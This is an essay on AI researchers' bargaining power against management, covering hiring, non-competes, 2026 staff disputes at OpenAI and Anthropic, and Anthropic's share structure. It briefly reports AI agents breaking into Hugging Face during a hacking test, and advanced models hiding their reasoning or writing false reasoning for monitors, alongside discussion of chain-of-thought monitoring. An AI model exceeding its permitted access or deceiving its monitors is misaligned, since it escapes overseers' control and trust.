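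Amodei worries that many of Anthropic's recruits come for the money, and Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the company now asks candidates about this bluntly in interviews.

He also tries to turn people's choice of employer into influence by asking new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After about five such messages, he says, a rival gets "really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. In Hirschman's terms, this adds voice to exit, so the company learns why it is losing people. It could work, especially for a practice that is easy to copy. But the story makes Anthropic look good, and Fore's article doesn't name a company that changed its policy as a result.

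### Does everything depend on 100 people?

Roy Bahat wrote in an essay for Brookings that the number of people who know how to build a leading model had grown since a technologist estimated it at about 100.

Taken literally, the claim doesn't fit the size of the teams. Google's July 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 has 3,295 authors. The Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 people in its report on DeepSeek-V3, including data labellers and business staff. If each of the 14 companies that had overtaken GPT-4 by October 2024 needed only ten people with the full set of skills, there would already be 140 such people.

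But an author list doesn't show how much each person contributed, and researchers' output is usually very uneven. Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis studied more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in *The Best and the Rest* (2012), and found that in most groups a few people accounted for far more of the output than a bell curve would predict. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had earlier proposed that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. By his rule, 57 people would have done half of the Gemini team's work. Later tests found that the rule fits few fields well, so this only illustrates how a team of thousands might depend heavily on a few dozen people.

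A person can also contribute a great deal without being irreplaceable. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied what happened after 112 eminent life scientists died early and unexpectedly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by a lasting 5 to 8%, so most of the work continued.

Recent departures are a rough test of how much losing prominent researchers hurts an AI company. OpenAI lost around a dozen to Meta in summer 2025, released GPT-5 that August, and then set more records on Epoch's index than anyone else. Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one week of June 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. The effect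 on Google may take longer to appear, because researchers who leave have often already done much of the work on the next model.

Bahat's technologist was probably right that a small group does work few others can do. But developers have so far coped with losing its members one at a time. Losing fifty at once, as OpenAI nearly did, would be harder to cope with.

### Skill and secrets

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which are useful to many employers, from specific skills, which are useful to only one. Working out why a training run is unstable is a general skill, while knowing whom to ask when a cluster at Google fails is specific to Google.

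A third kind of knowledge, especially valuable in AI, is knowledge of a rival's work, such as how it mixed its training data and which expensive experiments failed. Companies will pay a lot for a researcher who has this knowledge, which may partly explain the high pay, but she can sell it only once because it soon goes out of date. A second recruit from the same team also has less of it to offer. Recruits can't legally reveal trade secrets, and in September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's engineers to obtain them, which OpenAI denied.

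People's performance also depends on their colleagues more than their pay suggests. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda followed 1,052 star stock analysts in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008). When these analysts changed firms, their performance dropped and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest among those who moved alone. AI researchers also seem to see a benefit in moving with colleagues. Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai moved together from Google DeepMind to OpenAI in December 2024, then to Meta six months later.

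### What makes leaving easy or hard

California law voids almost any contract that stops people from working in their trade after they leave a job. An engineer in San Francisco can resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Meta on Monday. The rule dates from 1872, and since 2024 it has applied even to contracts signed in other states. The main exception is that people who sell a business may have to promise not to compete with the buyer.

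A researcher can change employers several times in a few years. Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 to help found Thinking Machines, rejoined OpenAI in early 2026 and started at Meta that August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in London had six-month non-competes and some senior researchers had year-long ones, during which DeepMind kept paying them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said that DeepMind staff wrote to him every week in despair about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Because AI companies' leads over one another are so short, a researcher's knowledge of her old company's methods is of little use after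 a year. A non-compete also weakens her threat to leave, because her new employer wouldn't immediately gain the work her old company lost. In November 2025, the British government began consulting on limiting or banning such clauses.

Equity can give employees a reason to stay where the law doesn't stop them from leaving. Technology companies typically grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over four years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. Many also make recruits wait before the first shares vest. OpenAI shortened this wait to six months and then dropped it in December 2025, which made joining less risky but also meant that employees lost less by leaving early. Some of Meta's stock grants reportedly vested immediately, which helped it attract people who were giving up shares elsewhere but left them with less reason to stay.

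### Hiring a team without buying the company

A large company can hire a start-up's founders and best researchers and pay to license its technology, without buying the start-up itself. The start-up uses the fee to pay its investors and carries on with the remaining staff. Because the larger company doesn't buy the shares, the deal can usually close faster than a takeover and with less scrutiny from competition authorities.

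Microsoft hired Inflection's team in 2024 in a deal worth about $650 million. Britain's competition authority decided that the hiring counted as a merger, then cleared it. Meta's deal with Scale was similar, although Meta also took a large stake.

Google used such a deal to get Shazeer back. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release a chatbot he and a colleague had built, and then co-founded Character.AI. Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back and made him a co-leader of Gemini, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), but he stayed less than two years.

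Team-hiring deals increase the bargaining power of a start-up's best-known researchers and can reduce everyone else's. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays for the whole company, and every employee with shares gets part of the price. In a team-hiring deal, the buyer chooses whom to hire, and the others may be left with shares in a company that has just lost its most valuable staff.

### Researchers who start their own companies

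Founding a company is the most direct way for researchers to gain formal control. Amodei, a research leader at OpenAI, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. He later said that it was "incredibly unproductive" to keep arguing with someone else's vision. In August 2026 Jeff Dean and three long-time colleagues left Google, where he had worked for 27 years, to found Discovery Loop. VietTimes attributes their departure to organisational friction rather than pay.

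Such founders no longer answer to managers, but they still need compute. Anthropic got much of its money and computing power from Amazon and Google, and Safe Superintelligence used Google's chips. In March 2026, Thinking Machines agreed to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia invested in the company. When a supplier also competes with a start-up, as Google does, it earns money from researchers it might otherwise have employed.

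Start-ups can also lose their founders, even when they refuse to be bought. Sutskever turned down an offer from Meta to buy Safe Superintelligence, and Meta hired Gross instead. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). The fourth, Lilian Weng, said in July 2026 that the job was damaging her health. Two days later, she was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead research on AI systems that improve themselves. According to daily.dev's *Meta hires five Thinking Machines Lab founders*, five founding members went to Meta after the start-up rejected a takeover offer.

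### From universities to industry

University professors could once build leading models without joining a company. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced researchers' careers using the affiliations listed on about 786,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. They found a growing net flow from universities to companies. Researchers who worked on deep learning, the approach behind current AI systems, were more likely to move, and so were those with more influential papers. After researchers moved, their citations rose at first, then declined the longer they stayed in industry.

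The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry also rose, from about 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*. The companies also recruit people who don't build models. Anthropic's recruits in the first half of 2026 included the economists Chad Jones, on leave from Stanford, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Jelani Nelson, who headed computer science at Berkeley, joined in July.

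Industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models released in 2025, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, compared with about 60% of notable models in 2023. Companies' share of published research is much smaller. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined almost 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers from 1998, 11% of those from 2020 and 9% of those from 2022. The recent fall may mean only that companies publish more through their own channels. These percentages are minimums because they count only the funders acknowledged in the papers.

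Cost probably explains most of the gap between papers and models. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, points out that a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that researchers now need permission from a few people at a few private companies to work at the frontier, and he calls for a publicly supported alternative with its own large computers.

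This weakens researchers, though their pay makes that hard to see. A professorship used to be a real alternative for researchers who disliked what their company was doing. Those who return to a university today can still do good work, but they will probably have to stop building frontier models. If they want to keep building them, their alternatives are other companies in the same race.

### Pay without command

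Employers can value a researcher highly and still overrule her. In December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models (Google said she had resigned). The signers of a letter supporting her included 2,695 Google employees, according to Jurowetzki and colleagues, but Google didn't take her back.

Meta's campaign gave researchers a great deal of money, but Zuckerberg still made the main decisions. He chose Wang, who had run a data company, to lead people with far more research experience. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, left after 12 years to found his own company. In October 2025, while still recruiting, Meta also cut about 600 AI jobs, many of them in research. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang was still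 in charge in November 2026 and was predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. Exame reports that some researchers fear this and want to make their money before their skills become less rare.

Besides pay, some researchers bargain for chips, a team of their own and freedom to choose their projects, and those who get them have real influence over research. But management can take these things back. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, struggled to get the computing power it had been promised. Researchers' bargaining power also depends on what their employer's competitors are doing. In 2021, Shazeer couldn't get Google to release a chatbot. By 2024 his abilities were much the same, but OpenAI had released a chatbot and Google wanted to catch up, so he had enough bargaining power to make Google pay $2.7 billion.

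In early 2025 Bahat thought that standout researchers could earn $5 million a year or more. Within months, Meta's bidding had pushed reported offers to many times that amount. There is no sign that researchers' influence over what companies train or release grew to match. Their pay shows that several rich companies wanted the same people, who could therefore demand a great deal of money.

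## Researchers against management at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Five disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are better evidence that researchers can change their employers' decisions than their high pay is. In these disputes, staff wanted things that executives hadn't yet agreed to, and many said so in public. They had no formal control over any of the decisions, but they got part of what they wanted in several of them.

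### Greg Brockman's political donations

Leading the Future is a network of American political groups that launched in August 2025 with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties, according to Fortune (2025). Its main group is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. The network wanted one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised the network $50 million and had paid half by the end of June 2026.

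The money was the Brockmans' own, so nobody at OpenAI had a formal right to stop them from giving it. *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* (Gold, 2026) describes a February memo in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told staff that the company wouldn't donate to such groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. That week, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group that campaigns for regulation.

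Many employees didn't find this separation convincing. Leading the Future was spending millions against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to explain how the company was connected to the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

OpenAI responded on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, saying that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The company also said employees were free to make their own political donations, Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said he was happy with the statement.

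The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. Transformer reported a belief in policy circles that he had also picked one of its two leaders, which neither organisation denied. The statement also omitted that the head of a sister group had described OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company paid anything. The sister group's head may have thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, the confusion that staff had complained about.

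In July *Wired* reported that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter AI rules. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*), so the total is weak evidence of a broad revolt. Gifts to candidates are somewhat better evidence. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, and only $28,000 of it came from Cerón Uribe. Brockman's side had still raised far more. By the end of June, Leading the Future's super PAC had raised $75.8 million, compared with about $742,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

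At the end of September, *The New York Times* reported that Brockman would not pay the second $25 million. He told staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The headline of *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from employees.

They probably deserve much of the credit, but Brockman had other reasons to stop. The network had spent about $8 million against Bores, who lost narrowly, and the winner then promised to pursue the same AI rules, according to Fortune (2026). By September OpenAI was also publicly asking for regulation while Brockman, its president, was paying for a campaign against candidates who wanted it.

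The campaign continued without the second payment, and in October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and the firm's two founders had together given the campaign $50 million.

### OpenAI's support for state AI laws

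OpenAI's management decides which bills the company supports. In spring 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees objected, and within weeks OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. In September it backed a California bill on independent audits at the last minute. The same month, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress passed the national requirements (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

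Researchers told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI in this direction. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI welcomed internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology".

The timing helps separate the effect of staff objections from that of outside pressure. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then had to answer to the public and politicians as well as its staff, and it would probably have moved towards regulation in September even if no employee had complained. But it had already changed its mind about Illinois by June, when the staff's objections were recent and outside pressure was weaker.

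Management may still have had commercial reasons for the Illinois decision. Lehane hoped that similar laws in a few large states would become the model for a federal law, and people close to the AI companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired three more people to work on state policy by early September. Staff pressure probably sped up the switch in Illinois, but it's less clear that OpenAI would have stuck with the first bill without it.

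Staff may also have influence that outsiders can't see. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If executives believe this, they may drop a policy before anyone protests, leaving no petition or meeting to show why.

Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and any order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, complained that Anthropic's secrecy had made it very hard for insiders to oppose the bill. After the text leaked, Dario Amodei admitted that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the bill.

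### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Jacob Coxon

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted an international effort to slow AI development until safety research could catch up, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, was one of 1,386 signatories. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, she guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. That would mean a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees, which is plausible given that Anthropic alone had 5,300 by November.

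Executives could slow down their own companies, but only governments could make every developer slow down. Wang described the letter as a request to the US government, so an executive could agree with it without having to do anything until the government acted.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had just published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which he said had alarmed him. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before 2030. His post got more than 100 million views in a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns.

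Coxon both left and spoke out, combining what Hirschman called exit and voice, whereas Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in silence. Anthropic could do without Coxon's work, but he had a huge audience, and his colleagues made it harder to dismiss him as one disgruntled man.

Days later Amodei published an essay on how to slow AI development, and Sam Altman also endorsed pacing it. Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside the company, with offices, badges and laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this, while other technology leaders rejected the suggestion that they couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

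The commitment had some practical effect. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", although Anthropic employees were not to tell them about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI ran a trial with researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings that it could share.

Governments did much less. No government is publicly known to have required developers to slow down, which the signatories had wanted most. In late September six technology executives, including Brockman, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that included working with independent auditors.

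Coxon and the signatories probably affected when executives spoke up, but it is less clear that they changed anyone's mind. Amodei had been warning about AI's dangers for years and seems to have wanted much the same thing as his critics, provided that rivals slowed down too. The Hugging Face break-in had also frightened the public before Coxon resigned.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who later joined OpenAI, led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way. By summer 2026, AI researchers were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less.

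In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, told colleagues he was worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. Management had the final say on both the proposal and METR's access.

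On 1 September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

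The Wall Street Journal and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, give both sides' explanations.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including his use of disappearing messages | It hadn't approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
| Balesni | Partly his use of disappearing messages | The same |
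| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem |

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three after an internal investigation, and that staff had used an app the company hadn't approved. Wang also accepts that she opened a sensitive email addressed to the executive. She says that this was a mistake, that she reported it at once, and that OpenAI had never acted on her request to remove her access.

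OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether any of them mishandled confidential information. OpenAI says it found a pattern of violations and did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never leaked anything and never got a written explanation. Greenblatt denies being the source of a leak. OpenAI later referred to a further breach of trust, according to thezvi, but didn't describe it. The company may have legal reasons for saying so little, but outsiders can't judge whether it was right to fire the researchers without seeing the evidence.

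On 8 October the three published a letter asking OpenAI to honour its commitment to outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable and let safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed". OpenAI went ahead with its trial of outside evaluators despite the dismissals. But Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations, and outside evaluators are much less useful if employees won't speak to them.

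### Whether to keep training stronger models

By late November the argument had moved on to whether developers should build more powerful models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep such models inside the company, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

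Balesni had raised some of the same fears. According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with the danger, and some feared the executives would put profits first.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training one recent model to improve security. Mills's sources are anonymous, and she doesn't estimate how many employees hold each view. Neither company has announced that it will stop training stronger models.

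If a company kept its strongest models internal, its staff would become more important as critics. Customers and independent researchers can test a released model, but they would know about an internal one only what the company or its employees chose to tell them. The nuclear scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were in a similar position, because the public could not read their advice.

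### The proposal to organise

Some employees have concluded that protesting alone is too risky. In late 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that AI staff should form their own organisations, and mentioned the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, an existing group that was looking into how to do so.

Researchers would not need a formal union at first. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. According to the blog, a company can't legally fire people for joining such a group, planning demands together or striking over working conditions. Some safety questions are also workplace questions, such as whistleblower protection or the size of the safety team. Researchers could also object to building systems that would automate their own jobs.

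The protection doesn't cover a strike over an issue unrelated to the workplace. Researchers might argue that an AI catastrophe would ruin their working conditions too, but according to the blog this argument would probably fail, because the catastrophe would harm everyone else just as much. Even when a strike is legal, the company can hire replacements and keep them afterwards. The Act also excludes supervisors and managers. Many senior researchers lead teams, so it may not protect the people who are hardest to replace.

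The blog responds that AI researchers are so scarce that they hardly need the law, since no company would want to fire dozens of them at once. That may be true, but OpenAI was willing to fire three. An organisation would help only if many researchers joined and would act together when the company punished a few of them.

Antitrust law limits what competing companies can agree to, so Altman and Amodei might both prefer to avoid a dangerous design but fear that promising each other to do so would be illegal. Astral Codex Ten suggests that their employees could make the promise instead, because the law gives unions more freedom to cooperate. If researchers at both companies refused to build models whose reasoning people can't read, neither company could argue that it had to build one first.

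Even according to the blog, this might be only borderline legal, especially if the executives had quietly encouraged it. American courts have long distrusted such arrangements. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its antitrust exemption when it joins with employers to restrict competition. Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design.

In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Kate Andrias, a Columbia Law School professor who supports organising, is more worried about how weakly the government enforces labour law. She points out that companies can delay recognising a union for years and face almost no penalty for illegally firing its organisers. Only 1.3% of American workers in professional and technical services belong to a union, compared with 6% across the private sector.

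Workers may find it easier to organise against threats to their own working lives. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the company's plan to train AI on records of how they used their computers.

Employees' wealth is another obstacle to organising. When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, getting Altman back would also protect the value of their shares. A strike to slow development would endanger that value, and the average Anthropic employee now has tens of millions of dollars at stake. Supporters of organising think researchers should act soon anyway, because AI may make them easier to replace. Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that researchers' bargaining power will disappear if they automate their own work.

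### Do researchers now rival executives?

Curi concludes that some researchers have become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over AI safety and regulation. Coxon's resignation supports this, since few executives have ever reached so many people in a day. But influencing public debate is easier than changing what a company trains. A person close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Someone frustrated by OpenAI's new support for regulation might well exaggerate its staff's role, and the White House called the company an incredible partner.

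Brockman's year is a good reason for doubt. He gave up a donation that his staff disliked, but in the same year he gained much more control over their work. *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by August he was running OpenAI's daily operations, although Altman remained chief executive. That month he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

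Executives mostly made small concessions in these disputes. Brockman saved $25 million by changing his mind, and endorsing a bill has little effect on a company until the bill becomes law. Allowing outside evaluators is a larger concession, because they may find things the company would rather keep private. Stopping the training of stronger models would be a far larger concession than any of these, and it is the clearest test of whether researchers can overrule management.

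### Whose views do the critics represent?

Most of the best-known critics at OpenAI work on safety. Wolfe works on alignment, Cerón Uribe has worked on limiting AI's harm to society, and the three people OpenAI fired were on its safety team. People who take such jobs are probably more worried than the average employee to begin with. Employees who are happy with the speed of development also have little reason to write an open letter.

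If Wang's guess is right, about nine in ten employees of frontier developers didn't sign "Pacing the Frontier". Some of them presumably disagreed with it. Others may have agreed but feared for their careers, or thought a letter would achieve nothing. OpenAI's dismissals have made the non-signers' motives even harder to judge, because employees now have more reason to keep quiet.

Political donations suggest that the concern extends beyond a few activists. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' donations were closer to Anthropic's politics than to Brockman's. But donors are also self-selected, and people can want AI regulation without wanting to stop training new models.

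Researchers and managers also don't form two clear camps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report about Astra "confused" but warned about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. He later proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, which Altman praised. The people Mills interviewed disagreed among themselves about whether the strongest models could be made safe.

Andrias argues that AI workers should have a say because they can see risks before regulators or the public can. That is a strong argument for protecting employees who speak out and for letting outsiders check what they report. It is a weaker argument for letting employees decide how fast AI should develop, since the public didn't choose them either.

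## Anthropic's stock market listing: founders, trustees, investors and suppliers

A few researchers at Anthropic have a legal right to make decisions because they founded the company, unlike the employees who challenged OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish a prospectus explaining who controls it. Seven founders who own about a tenth of the company can outvote all its other shareholders on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects part of the board. Amazon, Google and other suppliers have almost no votes, but Anthropic couldn't train a model without them.

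The listing, on 19 November, was the largest in history. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50, putting the company on track for a $2 trillion valuation, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

### Five classes of shares

Most companies have one class of shares, and each share carries a vote and a claim on the profits. Anthropic has five classes, which separate voting rights from claims on the profits. This table draws on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

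| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only for certain directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
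| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders usually end up with a smaller percentage of the votes. But the Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many other shares Anthropic issues.

Class N shares turn into Class A shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Such a buyer of Amazon's stake would therefore get votes that Amazon itself can't use. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit.

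Class E gives employees a small amount of formal control, much less than the board seat that Roy Bahat wanted for AI workers.

Shares with unequal votes have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Shares in technology companies with several classes also beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years of trading. That doesn't show that founder control helps companies, because investors are probably more willing to give up votes in companies they expect to do well.

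### How four people can outvote everyone else

The seven founders are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan. Their jointly owned company, Founder LLC, holds the Class F share. Each founder has one vote in it, and the majority decides. Wise points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) that any four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of Anthropic's votes, which is enough to win even if the other three and every other shareholder vote against them.

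If the founders can't reach a majority, for example because one abstains and the others split evenly, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The other shareholders could then decide the result.

The founders also own Class A shares, which each of them can vote separately. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives each founder about 3.2% of Class A after the listing. Since all of Class A together has 49.9% of the votes, that comes to 1.6% of the total. If all seven vote together, they have

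50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%

of the votes.

The founders' share of the profits is much smaller. Together they have about 1.67 billion shares, including options and shares they have yet to receive. If 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, the company has about 16.9 billion shares in total, and the founders own roughly 10% of it. Any four of them own less than 6%.

The investors who bought shares in the listing got far fewer votes for their money. At $83 a share, $81.3 billion buys about 980 million shares, which carry roughly 6.5% of the votes.

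The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. If they did so and nothing else changed, they would own about 2% of the company and still have 52% of the votes. They might also keep the votes attached to shares they have given away. Dario Amodei already votes 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds.

### What the trust can do

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep commercial pressure from overriding its mission of developing AI for humanity's benefit. The trust has five seats for people with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it is designed so that trustees have no financial interest in the company.

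Four of the trust's seats were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and under the original rules the trustees elect their successors for one-year terms. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

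The trust is supposed to elect a majority of the seven-member board, but it elects only three directors by itself, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Shareholders elect another three, so the founders can choose them. The trust's majority therefore depends on the seventh director, whom it nominates but can neither appoint nor remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

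Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The trust's power has therefore made it easier for the founders to block the trust's fourth director.

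If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was taking unacceptable risks with a new model, they couldn't dismiss him or stop the release themselves. They could replace their three directors with people who would vote to dismiss him, but they would need a fourth vote for a majority on the seven-member board. That vote would have to come from the seventh director, whom the founders could have kept off the board, or from one of the directors the founders elected.

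The founders and the trust each have three directors, one short of a majority, so each needs another director's vote. The founders can't remove the trust's directors. This gives the trust a strong position when the board is divided, but not control of the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees can't determine management's everyday decisions and "may not be able to remove a majority" of directors if they disagree with them.

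After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors asked Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening there too.

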